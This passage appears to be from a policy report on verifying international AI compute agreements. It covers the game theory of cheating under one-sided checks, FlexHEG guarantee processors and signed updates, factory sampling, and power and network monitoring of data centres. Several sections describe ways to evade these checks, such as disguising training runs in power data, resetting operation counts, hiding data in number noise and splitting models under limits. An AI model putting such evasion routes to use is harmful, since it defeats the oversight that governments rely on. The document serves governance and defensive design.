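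The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.56, and a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie state that level of risk as 1 / U(W), but their formula gives 1 − 1 / U(W), which is one third in their example, not two thirds.

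They assume each side can detect the other's cheating, but the figures below apply their formula to one-sided checks, which they do not analyse. Suppose the seller leads and would win an open race 80 per cent of the time, leaving the buyer 20 per cent. Suppose also that an unmonitored seller could cheat for long enough to win 95 per cent of the time.

| Outcome | Value to the seller | Value to the buyer, before counting the chips |
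|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open race with no agreement | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| One-sided checks, and the seller cheats | 1.28 | 0.07 |

Cheating gives the seller 1.35 × 0.95 = 1.28, more than it gets by keeping its word. The buyer is left with 1.35 × 0.05 = 0.07, less than the 0.27 it would get by refusing the agreement and racing. If the buyer expects the seller to cheat, it should sign only if the chips are worth at least 0.20 to it, a fifth of the value of a working agreement. That worth covers only what the chips would earn in ordinary uses, such as running AI services for businesses, so chips that also improved the buyer's chance in the race would be worth more.

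A stronger buyer would demand far more. With an even chance of winning an open race, the buyer would get 0.68 by refusing, so the chips would have to be worth about 0.61 for it to accept. Trust in the seller could make up for some of that value. If the chips' value is ignored, a buyer with a 20 per cent chance of winning should sign if it thinks the chance that the seller will keep its word is above 22 per cent, while a buyer with an even chance would need 65 per cent. But by these figures the seller also has a reason to cheat, and the buyer would have to rely on leaks or the seller's concern for its reputation.

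A chip that enforces the limit would be worse for the buyer than one that only reports compliance. If the buyer learned that the seller had cheated, a reporting chip would let it stop reporting and race to train a larger model, but an enforcing chip would still block the training. Aarne and Petrie warn of a similar imbalance if one state secretly finds a way around chips that enforce the rules for everyone. Under one-sided enforcement, the seller would have that advantage from the start.

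### Why the leader may refuse equal terms

Reciprocal checks would solve the buyer's problem if they let the buyer detect cheating early enough to keep the seller's chance of winning below 0.74, because the seller would then no longer gain by cheating secretly. But the seller has to agree to the checks, and in this example it would do better to refuse. Its 80 per cent chance of winning an open race is worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1.00 it would get from an equal agreement.

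The seller would change its mind if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, or if the buyer offered concessions worth more than 0.08. Aarne and Petrie write that, given plausible values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, and that a laggard could offer concessions if the leader would not. Under their central values the leader narrowly refuses, so its decision depends on small differences in how it judges the danger.

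The buyer has a strong reason to offer something in return for an equal agreement, which would raise the buyer's value from 0.27 to 1.00. China might offer secure supplies of rare earths, for example. But the two governments' values are on separate scales, so a large gain for Beijing does not mean that it has anything Washington wants as much as Beijing wants the agreement.

A country leading in AI might prefer to make a narrower promise. Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees, which stop either side from getting far ahead in AI, from sovereignty guarantees, which let a state keep developing AI if it promises not to threaten others, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They expect leaders to strongly favour sovereignty guarantees. Countries that are behind may push for limits on the race itself while they still have military and economic leverage, because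 a promise not to misuse a huge advantage would be hard to enforce once the leader had it. Even if Washington and Beijing both accepted equal checks in principle, they could still disagree about what to check.

### How much to trust the figures

The model's biggest simplification is to value defeat at zero, the same as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, and that this makes racing more attractive. If losing were worth 0.3 and all else stayed the same, cheating would become worthwhile at a 68 per cent chance of winning instead of 74. The leader would reject an equal agreement unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 21 per cent. Being cheated would be slightly less bad for the buyer, so the chips would need to be worth only 0.16 to it, instead of 0.20, for it to accept one-sided checks. One-sided terms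 therefore become more likely, because the seller is more reluctant to accept equal checks and the buyer needs less in return for unequal ones.

The game also has only two players and two choices. A real agreement might involve the European Union or India, and a government might refuse one inspection without abandoning the whole arrangement. Aarne and Petrie think handling such disputes well could matter a great deal in practice, but that adding them to the game would not change its basic relationships.

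*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to pause AI development, and it leads to the same result about one-sided checks from different assumptions. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both respect the pause and 1.0 in an open race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6. If only the follower were monitored, the leader would gain by cheating (3.2 instead of 2.5), and the follower would end up worse off than in an open race (0.6 instead of 1.0). Gan analyses the case where both countries are monitored, and finds that a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable in this example.

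In Gan's model, both countries also keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one that starts after two years needs under six. The monitoring needed therefore increases, and after nearly 19 months it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Gan chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them. He counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets a country might expose by allowing it, which could be the greater loss for the United States.

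Gan's example suggests another reason for a weaker country to hesitate. It assumes that each country holds half the power and that the agreement preserves this split. When Gan raises the leader's share to 55 per cent, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts less than 11 months. This difficulty does not appear in Aarne and Petrie's analysis because they assume that cooperation is worth the same to both sides. China might want a better deal than equal checks if those checks would lock in an American lead.

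*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a race in which a catastrophe can be worse than losing to a rival. If both governments fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and checks matter little. If they fear it somewhat less, each prefers a joint pause but worries that the other will race, and reciprocal checks help most. In another of the paper's cases, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. One-sided checks on the laggard would then bind the country that has a reason to race. A Chinese government would find this argument persuasive only if it believed Washington was that cautious.

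### Buyers outside the race

The UAE has behaved very differently from China. While negotiating for Nvidia chips, G42 offered security measures that it said would exceed its licence conditions, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In February 2026, after the first approvals, it announced a further system to reassure Washington, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). The company planned to build location verification and cryptographic tracking into its data centres and continuously report how it used the chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told The Circuit that the approach could be "unprecedented".

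The checks helped make the UAE acceptable, but they were not the only reason it gained access. In April the State Department tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes how the July rule removing G42's licensing requirement came after the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that the Commerce Department gave that support, along with trade, as its reasons. A buyer that copied G42's monitoring without fighting alongside the United States should not expect the same reward.

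When G42 speaks of equal treatment, it means investment rather than inspection. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer", according to Hit 96.7's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The Emiratis sought a stake in American compute, and Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts.

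Accepting one-sided checks makes sense for a country that does not expect to beat the United States to the most powerful AI. In the model, it gives up almost nothing by leaving the seller unchecked, because its chance of winning an open race is close to zero. It also relies on American military protection, so an American agency that knows where its chips are threatens it less than it threatens China. The same would be broadly true of a cloud company in Malaysia, although the Malaysian government has no comparable alliance with the United States and may be less comfortable with the checks.

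These buyers also have much less to prove in a location check. A Malaysian company only has to show that its chips are not in China. A Chinese company that had bought its chips lawfully could not pass that test, so Washington would want to know whether the chips were in a commercial data centre or a military laboratory, which might be a few streets apart. Timed signals could not distinguish the two. The United States would need precise locations or visits, and would be asking a rival for information that could help the United States choose targets in a war.

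Buyers outside the race can still object to other checks. The consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Estonia has dealt with this problem since 2019 by keeping copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. A Gulf government might likewise let Washington locate its chips but not see what they are computing.

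Limits on training would be even harder to accept. The July rule also gave eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, licence-free access to chips for their data centres in the UAE. If Washington restricted the size of the models that G42 could train but not the size of those companies' models, G42 would be at a disadvantage in its own country. The UAE would then have a commercial reason to ask what American companies were doing with their chips.

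## How could both sides trust the same checking device?

Beijing would not accept a certificate from an Nvidia server as proof of what American companies were doing with their chips, nor would Washington accept one from a Chinese server. The two governments would need a device that neither could secretly control. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, conceived the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, with something like this in mind. ARIA, a British government research agency, later commissioned a three-part study of the idea, published in April 2025.

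### What the device reads and what it sends out

In a FlexHEG, each AI chip is sealed in a secure enclosure with its memory and a small second chip called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card, which links a chip to the rest of the data centre, because another company can replace that card without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon already fits its own network cards.

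The guarantee processor could read the AI chip's memory, its instructions and its traffic with other chips. It could also measure the chip's power draw, as an existing prototype does. An owner cannot easily fake this measurement without altering the hardware. To confirm that the AI chip performed a calculation, the guarantee processor could repeat a small random part of it and compare the answers. For Nvidia's Blackwell chip, Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

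Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and attaches the count to any result it sends to another chip. The receiving processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, because a single running total would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000, but a running total on chip A would add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reach 5,000. Separate entries for a million chips take up about 30 megabytes, a small fraction of the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

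When training ends, the processors add up the entries and sign a certificate that training took fewer than 10^26 operations. The certificate does not have to include the exact number, the model's design or the training data. The owner decides whether to send it to anyone.

A developer might try to cheat by training a model up to the limit, copying it out and feeding it back in as new data, so that the count restarts from zero. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to confirm where incoming data came from, or would delay the data. With a three-month delay, a developer who trained in ten stages of 10^26 operations would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

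Not every rule can be checked by counting. The device cannot tell whether someone searching a program for security flaws means to fix them or exploit them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes how a developer could get around the limit by training several models that each stay under it and combining them into one system, although that system would probably perform worse than a single large model. Where a rule depends on judgement, such as whether a model is safe, an inspector might have to read the detailed logs in a controlled room and leave with only what she could remember.

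### Proving compliance and enforcing a rule

A checking device could either prove that its owner had kept a rule or force the owner to keep it. If the device only provides proof, a laboratory in Shanghai that exceeded the training limit would have no certificate to show, and Washington could infer a violation. A device that enforces the limit would block the training run. Proof works only if the other government is willing to react. Enforcement works even if the owner does not care about getting caught, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the rules.

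The two uses need different casings because only enforcement requires one that disables the chip. In one design, drilling through the casing changes the electrical resistance of a wire mesh in its wall. The device then erases its secret keys so that nobody can use it to sign false certificates. An enforcing device would also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor through the chip's circuits. The designers would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

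Repairs can look like tampering, because a technician has to open the casing to replace a broken part, much as an attacker would. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain something that breaks. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

Between proof and enforcement, there is a third option. An owner could place its own chips under a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early, and let others verify this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a binding commitment. Two governments could exchange such commitments in steps. The United States might commit a tenth of its chips, wait for China to do the same, and then commit another tenth, so neither would have to commit all its chips first.

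Dalrymple originally wanted the device to enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors now think early versions could not do this, because it would require almost flawless software and casings. Until those exist, somebody has to inspect the devices, which means keeping a register of their owners and locations. They also doubt that an early device could rule out a future update that made it report to the authorities. They think the nearest practical equivalent is probably a device that only provides proof or binding commitments and accepts no forced updates.

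Washington and Beijing would probably also find a proving device easier to accept, because it would not contain a ready-made mechanism for blocking the other side's work. A hidden flaw in it could still do serious harm by leaking secrets or producing false certificates.

### Why publishing the design may not be enough

The designers want the whole FlexHEG to be open source. That would largely answer the Chinese complaint that outsiders could not examine the H20's firmware. But a published design can still hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to two American encryption standards that people have suspected the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, of deliberately weakening.

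The older one is DES, a cipher from the 1970s. The NSA influenced the choice of the tables at its core, and nobody explained the choice at the time. Researchers learned in the 1990s that the tables protected against a form of attack that the public had only just discovered, so suspicion of the tables was largely mistaken, though the cipher's short key was a real weakness. The other standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, dates from the 2000s and generates random numbers. Cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output, and American officials withdrew it in 2014 after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion.

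Both designs were public, but a Chinese engineer who examined them in their first year could not have known that the suspicious part was sound in one and probably unsound in the other. Aarne and Petrie add that weaknesses may be harder to spot in a physical casing than in a cipher, because the design of physical defences is a less established science.

### Three ways to get a device that both sides accept

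The quickest way to start is to review an existing design. Engineers from each side would read the design documents and source code, ask the makers to justify each choice, and take apart samples to confirm that the hardware matches the documents. But commercial security features are rarely designed with a government attacker in mind, and chip makers cut testing short to get products out. Nvidia's modules are also closely tied to its other proprietary systems. Accelerators with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a scheme that relied on new firmware for Nvidia's components would leave an American company in control of that firmware. Aarne and Petrie think open designs from non-profit projects would avoid many of these problems, and they expect an existing design to serve mainly as a stopgap.

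**The two sides could design a new device together.** If engineers from both blocs had to justify every choice to each other, neither side could easily slip in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this approach may be necessary for the casing, because its security can't be proved mathematically the way some properties of software can. Joint design would take longer and require the kind of contact between specialists that ended in accusations of spying in the 1990s.

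Each bloc could build one of two guarantee processors in every device. Both processors would follow the same specification, and all data would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also add its own casing, one inside the other, to protect the component that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie guess that a second set of parts might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it believed the blocs were not colluding.

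A mismatch between two processors does not show which one is wrong, and either bloc could deliberately cause a mismatch to stop the other's chips. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and accepting the answer that two of them agree on, though they warn that a compromised processor might sabotage the chip. With two rival blocs, it is not obvious who would supply the third processor. A device that only provided proof could respond to a mismatch by withholding the certificate while leaving the chip running, which would reduce the damage.

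The American and Chinese blocs could also design and build the casings for each other's chips. Each side would want to make a strong casing, because a weak one would let its rival cheat. A hidden flaw would be of little use to the builder, since the owner could keep the builder's people away from the finished device.

Aarne and Petrie think this exchange would not work for the guarantee processor, because it has to accept outside instructions such as new licences. If American engineers built the processor in Chinese chips, a deliberate flaw in its licence check might let Washington restrict those chips in ways Beijing had never agreed to. If Chinese engineers built it alone, they could make it undercount China's training runs. Neither bloc would therefore accept a processor that its rival had built alone, whether in its own chips or in the rival's.

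Reviewers can check the device's software and the logical design of its processor once they are finished, so an existing open design might be enough for those, but the two sides may need to work on the casing together. For the processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes it easier to spot anything out of place, and an engineer can load a different but equivalent configuration, which would defeat many flaws planted at the factory.

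### Who signs the updates

A device that both sides have examined is only as trustworthy as its next software update. For a device that enforces rules, Aarne and Petrie propose that the factory store the public keys of a few "approvers", which would be major states or blocs. The system would then work as follows:

- The device installs an update only if every approver has signed it.
- Each update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and the device locks if no new one arrives.
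- If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Every approver has a veto, so nobody can pass a rule aimed at one country's chips or models. But the veto also lets the government least worried about a risk decide whether the rules get stricter.

The extension is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, one approver could lock every device in the world by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the device on its own chips would be most tempted to do this, because it could disable everyone else's chips.

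A state could also cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly signing an extension of the old ones for a hidden data centre. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but also makes extensions easier to block. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could threaten to block an extension unless the third gave in. Owners could also prove which version their chips were running, although a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could issue two conflicting versions unnoticed. They leave the details to later research.

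Approvers could vote on updates instead. If an update needed 7 of 10 votes, a state with 4 votes could block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives 3, but then the other 7 votes would be enough to pass it.) Aarne and Petrie expect the major powers to insist on enough votes to veto updates. Smaller countries might share one seat, and Malaysia would probably have to accept that.

When its rules expired, a device could also fall back on permanent basic permissions, covering small computations and perhaps certain models that the authorities had already declared safe. The owner would then keep some use of the chips during any dispute between governments. But nobody could force users to install a correction to these permissions, so a mistake could last as long as the hardware. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that early versions could include such permissions.

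An operating licence issued by the seller alone is simpler than these complicated arrangements, mainly because it gives the buyer no say. Petrie and Aarne describe a licence that also sets the oldest software version a chip may run, so the issuer could impose new rules as well as stop the chip. The table compares the seller-only licence with two shared arrangements.

| | Seller alone issues licences | Any one of several states can issue licences | All approvers sign updates and a majority can extend them |
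|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the buyer's chips | The seller | All the issuing states together | Enough approvers to block an extension |
| Who can change the rules | The seller | Depends on who signs the software | All the approvers together |
| Who can stop the seller's chips | Only the seller | Nobody, if the seller is an issuing state and keeps licensing them | Enough approvers to block an extension |

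A licence that any one state can issue cannot enforce a limit on the states themselves. China could break a training limit and keep licensing its own chips, and so could the United States. The arrangement with several approvers could hold both states to a limit, so it also requires more of Washington than the other arrangements do.

Device owners would not need an internet connection for any of this, because a signed update or licence can arrive on a disc. This matters for laboratories that keep their machines offline.

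### Checking the factory

A factory could still build something different from the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie would place a representative of each bloc in the factory and, where possible, lock the machines so that they could make only the approved processor. Finished processors would go at random to testing sites run by someone other than the manufacturer. Customers would also receive their devices at random, so that an attacker could not direct a bad batch to a particular data centre.

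The other government must also be able to tell a genuine device from a fake. Each device signs with its own key, and anyone checking the signature needs a reliable list of genuine keys. Chip makers normally supply such lists. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone could compare the lists.

Examiners would then take a small random sample, perhaps 1 device in 1,000, attack the casings and compare detailed images of the chips with the design. The value of the sample depends on how many bad devices an attacker needs. If examiners pick each device with probability p, the chance that they miss all n compromised devices is (1 − p)^n. The chance that they pick at least one is therefore

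1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 device in 1,000 is sampled and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 compromised devices, it is about 99 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also give the 63 per cent figure, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance that the sample contains no compromised devices.

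| Compromised devices | Chance of picking at least one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of picking at least one, sampling 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

Full imaging is expensive, and Aarne and Petrie would consider doing it on only some of the sampled chips. If examiners imaged one in ten of them, the lower odds of detection in the right-hand column would apply to any flaw that only imaging could reveal. The figures also assume that examiners recognise a flaw whenever they examine a device that has one.

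Checking a sample of chips at the factory would enforce a training limit much better than it would protect secrets. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would need thousands of compromised chips, so sampling would be a serious obstacle. But a spy might need only one compromised chip to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

Aarne and Petrie expect that detecting tampering after delivery would require inspectors to visit data centres and examine randomly chosen devices. They also propose that each device record when it was switched off, so that the owner would have to explain any gaps. None of this covers legacy chips, the AI chips already installed without the device, which would need their own register and inspections.

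### How much of this exists

Engineers have built several of the parts. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a "root of trust", a small component that guards a chip's keys and checks its software at start-up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests extending them into a guarantee processor that could also follow an AI workload and check it against a rule. Petrie and Aarne estimated that designing a suitable processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

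Strong casings also exist, but for smaller and cooler hardware. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The devices came from IBM and Private Machines and protect cryptographic processors. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its casing has to let air or liquid through to carry the heat away without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools.

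Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the expected wave of new data centres, and thought a dedicated project might achieve this in two to four years if the device proved easy to fit to existing machines. They estimated that chips with the device would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in advanced AI development if chip makers had to build it into new designs. The 2027 target now looks out of reach. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, from Oxford researchers, still listed monitors in a chip's memory and tamper-proof casings among proposed solutions, and focused on checks outside the chip instead.

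Most of the recorded funding comes from philanthropists. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* invited proposals for prototypes of FlexHEG chips. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for a wider range of work, including location checks and limits on how fast chips can communicate, and mentioned a possible treaty between the United States and China as one use. Even the full $10 million would only just reach the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives more detail on the Longview call, which sought designs that owners could deploy within one to five years, preferably on existing hardware, and that could withstand hacking by governments.

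The US Department of Defense is also paying for secure AI chips. Its GUARD project will develop a prototype secure graphics processor from mature commercial technology, according to the department's *Secure Edge* (2025). But the department wants to protect the processor from outside interference and give the United States an "asymmetric advantage" in AI. Its engineers may learn a great deal about casings, but Beijing could hardly accept a shared checking device that the US military built to keep rivals out.

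Security specialists have more doubts about the casing than about the software. Davidad's talk *flexHEG* cites HACMS, a project run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in the 2010s, as evidence that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. That is encouraging for the guarantee processor's code, but proving the code correct does not stop an attacker from opening the casing and reading the keys from the chip. The summary of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, names FlexHEG as a case where the usual protections may fall short, because an owner with unlimited time can take images of a chip, modify it and extract its secrets. Under a treaty, the owner would be a government with its own laboratories and full control of the building.

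Petrie and Aarne largely agree. They think states can probably defeat the best casings available today, but say it is hard to estimate how much effort each device would take. Whether the idea works may depend on that effort. If each chip took a laboratory several weeks, a government could break into a few but not the thousands it would need for a large training run. If one attack revealed a flaw that software could exploit on every device, the casing would offer little protection.

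Some designers would rather not depend on a casing that nobody has yet shown to work against a state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, proposes adding monitoring equipment, in principle made from off-the-shelf parts, to existing data centres. Guards and inspectors would check that the equipment was wired and installed correctly, but would not have to examine the inside of any chip in depth.

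## How could American data centres be checked without exposing their secrets?

If an agreement required a guarantee processor only in new chips, most American compute would go unchecked for years. The chips in today's data centres don't have one, and American companies probably own most of those chips. Under the same terms, a Chinese company that had just bought new chips would face the full check, while an American company could keep training on older ones.

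Replacing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion, and Epoch AI counts about five times that many frontier chips worldwide. Some recent chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets a chip run agreed code on data that the machine's operator cannot read, and then prove that it ran that code. Harack and colleagues think this could quickly bring an important part of the world's compute under checks. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could break the current versions, and note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own comparable features and AMD's. Beijing would also distrust reports from American hardware.

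The alternative is to leave the chips alone and watch the data centre around them.

### Counting chips and watching the doors

Governments would begin by asking owners of large data centres to declare where the centres are, how many chips they hold and what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues would ask this only of organisations with thousands of chips. They consider a list of sites much less sensitive than an account of the work, which would include models, data and code. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

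Inspectors would then check the list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could immediately send people to count chips and set up cameras to show that none left the building. Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors, which could reveal someone opening a rack but not what its chips were computing. After an intensive first round of checks, inspectors would return when the owner replaced equipment, when the other government raised a suspicion, or at random.

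This much inspection has a precedent. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would also gather AI chips into declared facilities, so inspectors would have fewer buildings to cover. Repairs may be a bigger nuisance than the visits, because AI chips fail often and an inspector might have to attend each replacement.

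A chip count already limits how much training a site can do. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform at most

20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

If an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 operations, this site could exceed the limit in 58 days. A data centre with 1,000 such chips would need more than three years. Inspectors could therefore largely ignore the small site unless it was working with others, but they would need to know what the large one was doing.

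### Measuring power

Training a large model produces a regular pattern in a data centre's electricity use. The chips compute together, then exchange results, and they draw less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. When chips answer users' requests (inference), power use also fluctuates, but without a steady rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose looking for this rhythm with a meter on the data centre's power supply, outside the owner's control. In simulated data where the owner did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five-minute recordings and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings with no training run. The meter needed only two readings a second.

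They then simulated eight ways to hide the training. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. In its most effective form, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training experiments, hiding also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

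These figures do not come from a real data centre, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The meter cannot measure the model's size. Under an agreement that allowed smaller training runs, an alarm would only show inspectors which hours the owner had to explain.

Sensors closer to the chip have worked well on real hardware. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, recorded 930 short traces and separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. He then disguised training as inference in four ways, and a strengthened detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises. But his probe took 10 million readings a second, and inspectors would need one beside every chip they wanted to monitor.

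Chips also have built-in counters for power, memory use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested how well such readings reveal training, using 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report that such counters identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 per cent in the hardest disguised cases. The owner also controls the hardware that contains the counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would rely on them mainly for domestic rules, where the owner cooperates.

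In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be hard to tell from power readings what a hostile state's chips were doing. The 2026 results make this look more achievable, though nobody has yet tried the method against a government cheating in a working data centre.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Someone has to examine the work in a declared training run to tell whether it followed the rules, because a power meter cannot show this. The main problem is examining the work without giving the other government a copy.

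Harack and colleagues would put devices in the network that calculate a cryptographic commitment, a short code derived from the data passing through. The code discloses nothing about the contents, but if the owner later substitutes different data, the codes will not match. The inspecting government receives the codes and the owner keeps the data.

Recording everything that chips send each other would be impractical, so the devices would sit around groups of chips or at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world and would not depend on a single processor that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which two or three independently built devices calculate the same codes and only the owner's device copies the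 readable data. They warn that an owner could still smuggle information out by hiding it in the last digits of ordinary numbers, where it would look like noise.

The owner would later send the data, encrypted, to another data centre that both governments had inspected, preferably in a neutral country. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, repeat a random part of the work and report whether it complied. They would then delete the data.

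Repeating the work exactly is difficult because honest runs can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, therefore accepts small differences, and a cheat would try to stay within them. Baker and colleagues add that an owner might hide other work by inventing records of training that never happened, so the checker would need further tests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the repetition by recording a model's state between blocks of its layers, so that the checker can re-run only the blocks it selects. It was designed for customers checking a commercial provider, which is an easier problem than checking a rival state.

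Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure for data centres that only run finished models. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the volume of data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but not have to see any code.

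The table compares these checks, along with evidence from employees.

| Check | What the inspecting state learns | What stays hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Where the chips are and how many there are | The computing | Possible now |
| Cameras and tamper sensors | Whether anyone moves or opens the equipment | The computing | Cameras possible now |
| Power meter for the building | When the chips seem to be training, and total power use | Models, data and code | Tested in simulation |
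| Network commitments | Codes that fix what the traffic was | The content of the traffic | Early designs |
| Slow outside connections | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | The computing | Probably minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared work happened and followed the rules | Models, data and code, if the shared site is secure | Needs a shared data centre and further research |
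| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees disclose | Whatever they keep to themselves | Possible soon, with uncertain results |

### Three schemes and their timetables

Baker and colleagues build their scheme from six layers: features inside the chips, network devices, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to check the whole agreement, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues think the layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. They expect states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

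The scheme from Harack and colleagues depends on a shared data centre that checks records from each country's own sites, produced by confidential computing, network devices or both. They think engineers might design, build and deploy checking devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take years. The whole scheme would take a few years of serious effort. Governments could start building the shared data centre at once, but securing it against major powers involves problems with no publicly known solution.

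Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research. The exception is one version of a FlexHEG, the checking device described in the previous section, which they think engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to admit more foreign inspectors than if they waited for better devices.

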